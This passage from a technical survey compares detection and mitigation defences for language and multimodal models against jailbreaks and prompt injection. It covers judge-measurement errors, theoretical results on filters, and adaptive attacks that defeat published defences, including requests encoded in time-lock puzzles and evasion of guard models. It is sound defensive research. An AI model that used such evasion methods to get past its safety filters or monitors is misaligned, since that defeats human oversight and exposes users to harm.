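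Low attack success on these models can reflect limited ability rather than safety. InstructBLIP often resisted FigStep only by repeating the text in the image, and MiniGPT-4 responded as if asked to generate a picture. A defence tested on such models has little harm to prevent, and a more capable model might need it more.

Hong and colleagues tested only text models, but they come closest to reporting all three costs together. They define each result by its model, attack, defence, prompt set and judge, written $\langle M,A,D,S,J\rangle$, and compare two results directly only when all five and their settings match. Their main experiment covers 11 models, 20 attacks, nine defences and three judges. The table shows averages for five defences on six commercial or hosted models. FollowBench measures how many of an instruction's constraints an answer satisfies.

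| Defence | Attack success, without → with | Multiple-choice accuracy (points) | FollowBench (points) | Seconds per run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Output filter | 26.5% → 2.7% | −60.6 | −71.5 | 9.1 |
| Back-translation | 26.5% → 4.6% | −78.5 | −51.9 | 15.1 |
| Input filter | 26.6% → 9.9% | −69.0 | −86.1 | 5.6 |
| JailGuard | 26.6% → 16.5% | −18.2 | −30.8 | 79.9 |
| SmoothLLM | 26.5% → 22.8% | −2.8 | −5.9 | 104.4 |

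Defences that stop more attacks mostly spoil more harmless answers, whichever strategy they follow. The two filters are crude word-list baselines, so their losses are weak evidence about trained guard models. Among the defences that need access to the model's internals, PrimeGuard, which routes requests by their intent and risk, did much better. On five open models it reduced attack success from 37.9% to 6.9%, but it also lowered multiple-choice accuracy by 4.0 points and the FollowBench score by 11.7.

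The same experiment shows why refusals are a poor measure of how much a mitigation reduces a model's usefulness. Back-translation, which reconstructs the prompt from the model's answer, raised refusals on harmless open-ended tasks by only 2.6 points but lowered the FollowBench score by 51.9 points. Counting only refusals would have made it look nearly harmless. JailGuard raised refusals much more, by 26.4 points, but lowered the FollowBench score less, by 30.8 points.

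Changing any part of the combination can change the result. When Hong and colleagues replaced only the assistant model that helps write one attack, the attack's success rate against Qwen3-8B rose from 27% to 61%. Ministral-8B complied with 55.2% of plain harmful requests but 24.8% on average when an attack was applied, partly because it could not decode the disguised requests. The 100 harmful prompts were deliberately chosen so that half were easy to get answered and half were hard, so the averages do not estimate how often attacks would succeed in real traffic.

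### When the defence changes the score

Even on identical tests, the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded may treat two defences differently. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, express the problem with the judge's own error rates. If $\alpha$ is the true attack success rate, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}]=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

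where TPR is the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. In their example, two systems are equally safe, with $\alpha=0.5$, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Suppose it has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system's answers, but 0.90 and 0.30 on the second's. The measured rates are then 46% and 60%. A defence that changes the wording of answers can produce such a gap between a model and its defended version.

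Nutfullin and colleagues found this happening in their own earlier experiments. They had tested simplified versions of published defences on eight InternVL and Qwen-VL models: a fixed safety prompt like AdaShield's, a prompt that makes the model reason about safety before answering, and the vote over noisy copies. They had scored the answers with a keyword rule. In their audit, they re-examined 28,000 answers to harmless questions, 500 for each model in each of seven configurations. The rule had flagged 7,532 of them, or 27%, as refusals, but the researchers estimated that the 28,000 answers contained only about 138 refusals, a rate of 0.52%.

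The rule counted an output as a refusal if it contained words such as "harmful", "unsafe" or "unethical". But the reasoning prompt asked the model whether the request involved "harmful, illegal, or unethical content". Given an innocent question, a model would write that the request was not harmful, illegal or unethical and then answer it, and the rule would record a refusal. Of the 7,376 answers wrongly flagged as refusals, 90% came from configurations with the reasoning prompt, and 96.2% of those matched the prompt's fixed wording.

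To estimate the true number of refusals, the team had a language model check 7,528 of the flagged outputs and 2,016 of the others. When the model labelled 580 outputs twice, its labels agreed 95.3% of the time overall, but agreement on the rare refusal label was only 18.2%, so the audit can't show which configuration refuses most. The gap between 7,532 and 138 is much more reliable, because the model would have to have missed thousands of refusals to produce it.

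This error makes a safety prompt look overcautious on harmless questions, and it also exaggerates how well the prompt works against attacks. If the model repeats the word "harmful" and then complies with a forbidden request, the keyword rule still counts the answer as safe. Adding both prompts raised the keyword safety score in 27 of 32 combinations of model and benchmark. For example, InternVL3.5-8B went from 88.2% to 100% on FigStep. Some of these gains may be real, but nobody can check because the archive no longer holds the individual answers.

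Keyword scoring doesn't inflate the score of a blocking detector in this way, because the detector's fixed refusal message really is a refusal. It doesn't inflate a purifier's score either, because a purifier adds no safety vocabulary to the prompt. Keyword scoring therefore favours prompt-based mitigations over both. Subtracting a constant can't correct this bias, because the size of the bias depends on the wording of each prompt and how often each model repeats it.

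The audit also excluded three of the seven planned attack benchmarks because the intended attacks had not reached the models, which can make any defence look effective. One benchmark had images for only 360 of its 2,000 entries, and the software silently sent text alone for the rest. Another used a random rectangle instead of an optimised patch.

Keyword rules can also make attacks look much stronger than they are. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and tested them on three text models. The attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to keyword matching, but in 2.7% according to a language model that also judged whether answers were specific and convincing. On one model, 31 of 50 selected answers only translated the request back into English and contained no refusal words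 or harmful information.

Using a language model as the judge doesn't remove the problem. Hong and colleagues had the same judge score the same saved answers twice, once with the original harmful request and once with the attacker's rewritten prompt. Attack success was 3% to 18% with the original request and 83% to 94% with the rewritten one, depending on which assistant had written the attack. Results also varied with the choice of judge. RPO, a safety-prompt defence, increased attack success by 3.2 points when scored by their main judge but had no clear effect when scored by another. For the image attack FigStep, Weng and colleagues measured average success without a defence at 51.7% with GPT-4 as the judge and 25.1% with a dedicated classifier. They suspect that GPT-4 counts a description of a harmful image as harmful.

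The number of attempts also affects the comparison. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p=0.01$, this chance is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for 90. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times without any jailbreak, and their stricter judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. A defence tested with one attempt per request may therefore look much stronger than one tested with many.

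### Fifteen defences and one missing number

Sun, Chang and colleagues, in *The Security-Safety Continuum of Multimodal Foundation Models*, evaluated 15 defences and concluded that system-level filters are more promising than model-level defences. In their main system-level defence, GPT-3.5 Turbo reads each answer and blocks unsafe ones. The model-level defences include JPEG compression and a neural network that purifies images.

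Images perturbed without limit jailbroke MiniGPT-4 in 85% of cases. JPEG compression reduced this to 32.5%, the neural purifier to 52.5% and the output filter to 2.5%. Software that reads text in images reduced FigStep's success on MiniGPT-4 only from 64% to 56%, while the filter reduced it to 30% and the two together to 20%. On GPT-4o, the filter reduced FigStep's success from 32% to 8%. The tests used 40 perturbation-based jailbreaks and 50 FigStep requests, so the filter's 2.5% is a single prompt, but its lead over compression is too large to be due to sampling chance.

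These results support using an output filter against jailbreaks, but they do not show that it is the better defence overall, because Sun and colleagues give no false positive rate for it. The filter's instructions treat legal opinions, financial advice and health consultations as violations, along with violence and fraud, so someone who photographs a medicine label and asks about the dose could easily get a refusal. In the same study, a language model prompted to spot prompt injections flagged 69% of harmless text messages, while DataSentinel, a detector fine-tuned for the task, flagged 1%.

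The comparison between levels also depends on the attacker's goal. When Sun and colleagues altered both images and captions to disrupt image-to-text retrieval, accuracy fell from 77.9% to 6.6%. JPEG compression and a spelling and grammar checker together raised it to 51.8%. An output filter for harmful content would be little help against this kind of attack.

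## Is detection easier than mitigation in theory?

Noticing damage seems easier than repairing it. If someone copies a credit card number with one wrong digit, the check digit reveals a mistake but not which digit to change. Many researchers have worked on detecting adversarial images because they expected it to be easier than classifying them correctly. For small perturbations and questions with one right answer, detection is easier, but only by a factor of two in the size of the perturbation, if one ignores computing time. For open-ended answers, cryptographers have constructed a task in which mitigation is possible but detection is not.

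### Robustness with and without rejection

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) compares two kinds of image classifier. The first must label every image, so it has to find the right label even under attack, as a mitigation does. The second is a detector, which can either label an image or reject it by outputting $\bot$.

Let $(x,y)$ be an ordinary image and its correct label, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and let $d$ measure the distance between images. For a classifier $f$ that must always answer, the robust risk at budget $\epsilon$ is

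$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv}}(f)=\Pr\big[\,f(\hat x)\ne y\ \text{for some}\ \hat x\ \text{with}\ d(x,\hat x)\le\epsilon\,\big]$$

An image counts as a failure if even one perturbation within the budget produces a wrong label. For a classifier that may reject, the robust risk is

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f)=\Pr\big[\,f(x)\ne y,\ \text{or}\ f(\hat x)\notin\{y,\bot\}\ \text{for some}\ \hat x\ \text{with}\ d(x,\hat x)\le\epsilon\,\big]$$

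The detector may now either label the altered image $\hat x$ correctly or reject it, but it must still label the unaltered image $x$ correctly. Otherwise it could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Both definitions use the worst possible perturbation, so a defence with low risk protects even against an attacker who knows how it works.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

A number line can illustrate the central argument. Suppose the only clean inputs are 0, with label A, and 10, with label B. A detector answers A within 1 of 0, answers B within 1 of 10, and rejects everything else. An attacker who shifts 0 by 8 reaches 8, which the detector rejects. No smaller shift produces the wrong label, so the detector withstands shifts of up to 8.

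We can use this detector to build a classifier that withstands shifts of 4. If the detector accepts the input, the classifier uses the detector's label. Otherwise, it searches for an accepted point within 4 of the input and uses that point's label. For an input at 4, the search covers 0 to 8. The only accepted points in that range lie between 0 and 1, so the classifier returns A. For an input at 6, the search covers 2 to 10 and finds an accepted point labeled B.

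No classifier can withstand shifts of 5, because $0+5$ and $10-5$ are the same input with two different correct labels. A detector can reject that input, so it can tolerate shifts about twice as large.

For images, the classifier searches within $\epsilon/2$ of the input and guesses at random if it finds no accepted point. Suppose it mislabels an altered image $\hat x$ that lies within $\epsilon/2$ of a clean image $x$. There are three possible reasons:

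1. The detector gave $\hat x$ the wrong label.
2. The search found an accepted image $x'$ with the wrong label. Since $x'$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$, and $\hat x$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, the triangle inequality puts $x'$ within $\epsilon$ of $x$.
3. The search found nothing. The clean image $x$ was within the search radius, so the detector must have rejected it.

Each of these counts as a failure of the detector on $x$. The classifier therefore fails on no more images than the detector does:

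$$R^{\epsilon/2}_{\text{adv}}(f_{\text{clf}})\le R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f_{\text{det}})$$

Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect $\alpha$ errors can correct $\alpha/2$ of them.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled point within $\epsilon/2$. On the number line, a classifier that picks the nearer clean input becomes a detector that rejects everything between 1 and 9. For images, suppose the detector accepts an altered image $\hat x$, within $\epsilon$ of $x$, and gives it the wrong label. Every image within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ must then have that wrong label, including the midpoint between $\hat x$ and $x$. But the midpoint is also within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, so the robust classifier must label it correctly, which is a contradiction. The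 proof requires such a midpoint, which exists for the usual measures of pixel changes but not for every measure of distance.

The two constructions differ in their accuracy on clean images. The classifier built from a detector is at least as accurate on them as the detector was. The detector built from a classifier can be much less accurate than the classifier, because it rejects every clean image that a small perturbation could make the classifier label differently. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the best classifier when Tramèr wrote had a robust accuracy of about 79% against perturbations of up to 4/255. A detector built from that classifier would withstand perturbations of up to 8/255 but would correctly label only about 79% of clean images.

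Neither construction is practical for images. With a search radius of 4/255, each colour value has up to nine possible settings, so the number of candidates for a 224 × 224 pixel colour image has more than 140,000 digits. More efficient search methods exist, but none reliably finds the right point for a neural network.

### A check on published detectors

Even an impractical classifier is useful for judging whether a detector's reported results are plausible. Suppose a team reports a detector with 90% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Ignoring computing time, this implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, which is 11 points above the record in 2022. Researchers would have immediately disbelieved a report of that classifier at the time, even though the detector result sounds modest.

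This argument might not hold if more computing time made classifiers more robust. Tramèr argues that nobody knows how to achieve this, and that the main limit seems to be a lack of training data. Classifiers trained on attacked images already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images they trained on, but this robustness doesn't carry over to new images. The construction uses the detector without additional training data, so it would be surprising if it beat every known classifier.

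Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, Tramèr subtracted the false positive rate, the miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100% to get a lower bound on robust accuracy. For one CIFAR-10 detector, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best classifier at half the perturbation budget reached 10%.

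The table shows five of the results. An $\ell_2$ budget limits the length of the whole change, and an $\ell_\infty$ budget limits the change to each value. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

| Images | Detector's budget | Implied accuracy with rejection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| MNIST | $\ell_2$, 8.9 | at least 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
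| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the reported results implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. The MNIST result in the first row can't be correct for worst-case attacks. The attack budget is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often turn one digit into another. Most developers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and later attacks broke several of them.

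Certified defences, whose robustness is proved mathematically, closely match the factor of two. One certified classifier reached 39% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4/255, and a separately developed certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. At twice those budgets, the classifier reached 33% and the detector 32%.

The definition of robust risk with rejection has its own weakness, because it doesn't penalize rejecting an altered image. On the number line, the detector rejects an input at 1.5, although that input almost certainly came from 0. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object that this leads detectors to reject many slightly perturbed images that they could have classified correctly. They instead give each rejection a penalty that stays the same or falls as the perturbation grows. This fits the road sign example better, since a driver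 is worse off when the system rejects a barely altered stop sign. A detector with a low robust risk by Tramèr's definition can therefore still serve its users badly.

The reduction can also help design defences. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) applies it to learners that can reject inputs and see the unlabelled test inputs before classifying them. For bounded perturbations, combining these two abilities reduces the amount of training data needed in theory.

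### When many answers are right

Most requests to an MLLM have more than one good answer. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, therefore define the two strategies without assuming a single correct label or a limit on the size of the attacker's changes. Their definitions describe an exchange between a defender and an attacker:

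1. The defender trains a model $f$ and shows it to the attacker, but may keep some information private.
2. The attacker sends a batch of inputs $\mathbf{x}$.
3. A defence by detection returns a flag $b$, which is 1 if the batch looks adversarial. A defence by mitigation returns new answers $\mathbf{y}$ as well as a flag.

Either way, the model must be accurate on ordinary inputs, and the defence must rarely flag them. Let $\mathrm{err}$ be the share of answers in the batch that are wrong. With high probability, any attack that runs in a reasonable time must then satisfy

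$$\text{detection:}\quad \mathrm{err}(\mathbf{x},f(\mathbf{x}))\le\epsilon\ \ \text{or}\ \ b=1$$

$$\text{mitigation:}\quad \mathrm{err}(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})\le\epsilon\ \ \text{or}\ \ b=1$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tolerated error rate, not a perturbation budget. A mitigation may also raise the flag, so we can turn any detector into a mitigation by returning the model's own answers with the detector's flag. Mitigation in this sense therefore can't be harder than detection. A purifier that must answer every request has to meet a stricter requirement.

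For classification, mitigation isn't easier than detection either. A defender with a mitigation can build a detector by comparing the mitigation's answers with the model's original ones. On a batch of 1,000 ordinary inputs with $\epsilon=1\%$, the model and the mitigation each make at most about 20 mistakes, so they disagree at most about 40 times. The detector flags any batch with more than 40 disagreements. If an attack caused more than 70 model errors but no more than 40 disagreements, the mitigation would also have to be wrong more than 30 times without raising its own flag, which its guarantee makes unlikely.

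Feature squeezing, which compares a model's predictions before and after simplifying an image, is an informal version of this. Building the detector takes little more computation than running the mitigation once, whereas Tramèr's constructions need an intractable search. The factor of two also disappears, because a mitigation that can flag inputs doesn't have to label the input at 5 on the number line.

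The comparison stops working when questions have many right answers. Two good descriptions of the same photograph differ, so a disagreement doesn't show that either is wrong. Gluch and Goldwasser prove that a task with many right answers can allow mitigation but not detection, by constructing one.

The task uses digital signatures, strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce. An input at level $k$ includes a proof that its maker held $k$ different signatures, and a valid answer must reach at least level $k+\lfloor\sqrt{k}\rfloor$. The defender and attacker can get signatures only by drawing samples of the task. A model trained on $K$ samples can therefore answer inputs only up to roughly level $K$.

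With $K=10{,}000$, an attacker can start with a level-1 question and feed each of the model's answers back as the next question. Each round raises the level $k$ by about $\sqrt{k}$, so after around 200 rounds the question is too hard for the model. The attacker then encrypts it. Half of all ordinary questions in this task are also encrypted, so a detector can't tell that this one is unusually hard.

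The defender doesn't need to know this to mitigate an attack. After the question arrives, the defender draws on the order of $\sqrt{K}$ fresh samples (100 in this example) and adds their signatures to those kept from training, which is enough to answer at the higher level. The encryption scheme allows computation on encrypted data, so the defender can write the answer without decrypting the question.

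The mitigation works as long as the attacker has far fewer than $K$ samples. Detection fails even if the attacker has only a fixed number of samples and the detector has many more than the model was trained on. The proof assumes that three cryptographic tools exist:

- **Strongly unforgeable signatures:** nobody without the key can make a new signature, even after seeing many others.
- **Zero-knowledge succinct proofs (zk-SNARKs):** a short, publicly checkable proof shows that someone holds $k$ signatures without revealing them.
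- **Identity-based fully homomorphic encryption:** anyone can compute on encrypted data, and special keys decrypt only part of it. The attacker uses such a key to check that the model really fails on the encrypted question.

A revised version of the paper adds a similar task based on computing time instead of samples. In this task, the defender continues a long computation for a relatively small number of steps after the question arrives. Mitigation succeeds in both tasks because the defender uses resources that the published model did not have.

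### Filters that are weaker than the model

Guard models and prompt filters are usually much smaller than the models they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that an attacker can exploit this difference for at least some models. They use a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. One such puzzle asks for

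$$r^{2^t}\bmod n,\qquad n=pq$$

where $p$ and $q$ are large primes. Without knowing $p$ and $q$, the only known way to solve the puzzle is to square $r$ and take the remainder $t$ times in a row, and extra processors don't help. The maker knows the primes and can first reduce the exponent $2^t$ modulo $(p-1)(q-1)$. As a toy example, let $p=7$, $q=11$, $r=2$ and $t=10$. The solver squares ten times and gets 16. The maker calculates that $2^{10}$ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and gets $2^4=16$ directly. With a huge $t$, the maker's shortcut saves an enormous amount of time.

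The attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle that looks like a random string. Programs that generate text use random numbers to choose between possible words. The attacker replaces those numbers with the string to generate an innocent-looking prompt, such as a request for a poem. The constructed model recovers the string from the choice of words, solves the puzzle and follows the hidden request. A filter that runs significantly faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time or distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one, so it can't block the attack without also blocking ordinary prompts.

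The theorem holds for any definition of harm, but only for a specially constructed model. Ball and colleagues acknowledge in this first version that the model's behaviour may be contrived. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), Ball, Gluch and colleagues respond that an outside body imposing a filter can't see inside the model, so its filter would have to work for every possible model. They also found that real models can decode simple ciphers that filters miss. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) treats the filter's smaller computing budget as a basic feature of current systems.

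Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result more broadly than the theorem does, saying it should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology. The theorem shows only that no fast filter is safe for every model, so a particular model may still be safe with one. For example, a model that can't recover hidden randomness from a poem isn't vulnerable to this attack.

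Ball and colleagues prove a second result about output filters, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. It assumes that the harm in an answer is hard to recognise, as with a business plan whose damage appears only years later. They note that output filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested such a case. A filter that searched each response for known secret values let none through in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence eventually failed. The filter had a short list to check and didn't need to understand the attack.

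*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that some policies rule out a perfect output filter, however much time it has. If a model can produce any finite text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can always decide whether an output breaks the policy. No such algorithm exists for some policies about what a program will do when run. Every filter for such a policy makes infinitely many mistakes, but this doesn't set a minimum error rate in practice, because users might rarely encounter those outputs. If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect filter exists in principle, because it could check each output against a finite list of forbidden ones. In that case, Ball and colleagues' results still limit how quickly a filter could tell forbidden outputs from permitted ones.

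Mitigation filters, which rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them, also have a theoretical limit. Ball and colleagues connect them with watermarking, which hides a signal in a text's word choices. If a watermark can survive a certain class of edits, an attacker can hide a harmful request that survives any efficient filter limited to those edits. But no known watermark provably survives every edit that preserves a text's meaning, so a filter that thoroughly paraphrases each prompt might destroy a request hidden in the prompt's wording without detecting it. Similarly, the mitigation in Gluch and Goldwasser's task works without recognising the hard question.

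### A limit on rewriting inputs

Another result favours detection. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a defence $D$ that rewrites each input before the model receives it. They prove that such a defence can't have all three of these properties:

- **Continuity:** similar inputs have similar rewritten versions.
- **Utility preservation:** safe inputs stay unchanged.
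- **Completeness:** every rewritten input is safe.

The proof assumes that safe and unsafe inputs both exist and together form one connected space, as the points on a line do. Suppose inputs run from 0 to 10, each input's harm score equals its position, and only scores below 5 are safe. The defence must leave safe inputs such as 4.9, 4.99 and 4.999 unchanged. Because it is continuous, it must also leave 5 unchanged, even though 5 is unsafe.

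This guarantees only one borderline failure, which may do little harm. Bhatt and colleagues show that a whole region remains unsafe if the harm score rises steeply enough just beyond the threshold. Let $K$ be a limit on how much the defence can stretch distances between inputs, and let $\ell$ be the fastest rate at which rewriting changes the score. The region exists if the score rises faster than $\ell(K+1)$ in some direction from a borderline input that the defence leaves unchanged. Researchers would have to measure whether a real model meets this condition.

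Among the defences for MLLMs, image purifiers come closest to meeting the theorem's assumptions, because pixel values vary almost continuously. But purifiers usually alter safe images too, so they lack the second property, leaving safe inputs unchanged. A relaxed version of the theorem covers defences that change the harm score of safe inputs by at most $\varepsilon$. Under such a defence, at least one borderline input keeps a score of at least the threshold minus $\varepsilon$. This limit weakens as purifiers are allowed to change the scores of safe images more.

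Bhatt and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply to systems that can reject inputs. A detector can accept an input with a harm score of 4.99 and refuse one with a score of 5, because its response is allowed to jump from an answer to a refusal. It avoids the difficulty by not having to answer every input, but it still has to judge the harm score correctly.

### What carries over to multimodal models

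Tramèr's argument applies most directly to small perturbations and short answers, such as whether a road sign says "stop" or "go", and in those cases it can help in judging detectors for MLLMs. FeatureLens, which classifies images by 51 simple statistics, was 86.82% accurate at 16/255 on roughly equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so its false positive and miss rates add up to about 26%. If it worked equally well against every perturbation of that size, using it to protect an image classifier with 80% ordinary accuracy would imply that a classifier with a robust accuracy of about 54% at 8/255 is possible. The best ImageNet classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 30%, even at the smaller budget of 5/255. Yang and colleagues don't claim that FeatureLens protects against every perturbation, and the calculation suggests that a better attack would lower its accuracy considerably.

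The argument doesn't cover structure-based attacks, because a forbidden request drawn as text isn't a slightly altered copy of a harmless image, so no small $\epsilon$ covers it. It also doesn't cover stickers, because researchers usually measure a patch by its number of adjoining pixels. Changing a small patch in one corner of an image and then another in the opposite corner doesn't produce a single patch of twice the size, so this measure violates the triangle inequality, which the second step of Tramèr's proof needs. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether detecting stickers is much easier than mitigating them.

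Open-ended answers can sometimes be reduced to a few classes. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies smoothing to generated text by using a judge model to label each answer "harmful" or "harmless", or by grouping answers that mean the same thing. Reducing answers this way would also let a defender compare a jailbroken answer with a mitigated one, as in Gluch and Goldwasser's result for classification. However, the comparison would add little if the judge could reliably recognise harmful answers, because the judge would already be a good output filter. The comparison is more useful when the model misreads an image. If the model's original answer is "stop" and the mitigated answer is "go", at least one of them is wrong, although neither is harmful.

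The separation between mitigation and detection shows only that a gap is possible for descriptions, summaries and advice. Gluch and Goldwasser's task consists of signatures, proofs and encrypted strings, and the detector can't read half of its ordinary inputs. Photographs and menus aren't encrypted in this way. The defender in this task also needs fresh samples that the attacker hasn't seen, whereas most purifiers and safety prompts use only components fixed in advance, which an attacker may be able to copy.

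## What happens when the attacker knows the defence?

An attacker who can copy a defence can try attacks on it in private and send only the ones that work. Most published figures for detectors and mitigations come from static tests, in which the attacks aren't adapted to the defence. When researchers let the attacker adapt, the defence usually does worse and sometimes stops almost nothing.

### What the attacker has to change

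An attacker facing a detector needs an input that still achieves the attack's goal but that the detector classifies as harmless. For example, if the detector flags the line on the menu that tells the model to recommend the soup, the attacker needs a line that has the same effect but reads like ordinary menu text.

Against a mitigation, an attack only has to work, but it must do so after the defence has changed the input, the prompt or the answer. For example, if a purifier blurs small print, the attacker needs text that stays legible.

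A blocking detector leaves the model unchanged. Any attack that gets past it would also have worked without it, so adding the detector can't create new ways to get a forbidden answer. A mitigation can, because it changes how the system answers. For example, an image that the original model described correctly might mislead it after purification. But a detector lets attackers try to disrupt the service by triggering false alarms.

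The second condition is often easy for the attacker to meet. A detector usually reduces an image to a single score, while the attacker can adjust every pixel. Many images can mislead the model, and the attacker needs only one that the detector scores as harmless.

### How a test can overstate a defence

Many defences choose noise, crops or helper models at random for each request. Suppose a defence picks one of ten image filters at random. An attack computed against one filter may work only when that filter comes up, a tenth of the time. A tester could mistake the low success rate for robustness, even though another image might work against most of the filters. A sound test therefore searches for attacks that work on average over the random choices, using enough random draws to estimate that average well.

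Randomness also gives the attacker a new chance with every request, so an attack that usually fails may succeed if the attacker keeps sending it.

Missing gradients cause a different error. Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest ten. Raising a value from 121 to 122 leaves the output at 120, so the gradient is zero, but raising it from 124 to 126 changes the output to 130. A program that follows the gradient stays at its starting point, even if a successful attack is only a few steps away. The tester has to approximate the gradient or search without one. The learned codebook in *Q-MLLM* needs the same kind of test.

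In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) set a demanding standard for adaptive tests. Their attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power, because they want to find out whether the defence can be broken, not how much effort that takes. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in a day. They recommend using human attackers as well as automated attacks. They also checked every successful attack by hand, since an attack can fool the model that scores the answers. Even if a thorough attack fails, that doesn't prove the defence is robust.

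A few simple checks can also reveal a weak adaptive test. An attacker who knows the defence can always fall back on the old attack, so the defence should never do better in the adaptive test than in the static one. A larger perturbation budget should help the attacker, and the attack should severely damage the undefended model. Both tests should use the same inputs and the same budget, because otherwise the difference between their results may be unrelated to the attacker's knowledge.

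### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors for image classifiers from seven recent papers. They first used a strong attack that was not designed to evade the detectors, and six performed much worse than their developers had believed. They then designed a separate attack for each detector, with full knowledge of how it worked, and evaded all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

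The third kind of attacker knew the type of detector but not its parameters. This attacker trained a similar detector, designed an attack against it, and then used that attack on the real one. These attacks also evaded detection, even though the parameters were secret.

Two of the detectors were classifiers trained on attacked images. On handwritten digits, they caught 98.5% and 98% of the attacks designed without them in mind, but none of the attacks designed to evade them. To evade them, the attacker only had to change the images slightly more. The average size of the change rose from 2.05 without a detector to 2.26 with one of them and 2.31 with the other. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the increase was under 5%. The detectors did badly on these photographs even when the attacks weren't designed to evade them, catching 70% of the attacks only by also flagging 40% of harmless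 images.

Carlini and Wagner also found that the most obvious way to set up an adaptive attack often makes a detector look much more robust than it is. A developer's failed first attempt to break a new detector is therefore weak evidence that the detector works.

### Twelve language-model defences in 2025

By 2025, according to Nasr and colleagues, most developers of language-model defences were still testing them against fixed collections of old attacks or general-purpose attack programs with little computing power. The team tested 12 defences with stronger, adaptive attacks. All the experiments used text, so they give no direct evidence about attacks hidden in images or sound.

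The defences divide evenly between the two strategies. Six are mitigations, which change the prompt or retrain the model, and six are detectors.

| Type | Defence | Strategy | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Prompts | Spotlighting | Mitigation | over 95% |
| Prompts | Prompt Sandwiching | Mitigation | over 95% |
| Prompts | RPO | Mitigation | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Mitigation | 100% |
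| Training | StruQ | Mitigation | every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Mitigation | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detection | over 90% each |
| Filters | PIGuard | Detection | 71% |
| Hidden checks | DataSentinel | Detection | every case tested |
| Hidden checks | MELON | Detection | 95% |

Spotlighting marks the trusted part of the prompt, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside content. On a standard set of injections, attacks against these two defences succeeded as little as 1% of the time. MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of injections, had a reported rate of 2%. Nasr and colleagues compare MetaSecAlign's failure with image classification, where training on a fixed set of attacks also gave no lasting protection. Training helps more when developers keep generating new attacks against the model as it learns,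 though mainly against attacks of the same kind.

At least three of the four filters are small models. Many of the inputs that got past the filters contained nothing obviously harmful, so a stricter threshold would also have blocked more ordinary text. The attacker saw the filter's decision and confidence score after each attempt, which is more feedback than many services give. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

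The hidden checks depend partly on secrecy. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless substitute request and raises an alarm if the model takes the same action in both runs. Even when the attacker knew nothing about MELON, attacks succeeded 76% of the time. The rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

These results do not show which strategy is more robust. Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each defence on the benchmark its developers had used, and they warn against comparing the figures. PIGuard's 71% could reflect a better filter, a harder benchmark or an attack less suited to it.

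The team also ran a public competition with over 500 participants. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of test cases, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. The participants found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching. A developer who tests only with automated attacks can therefore miss weaknesses that people find.

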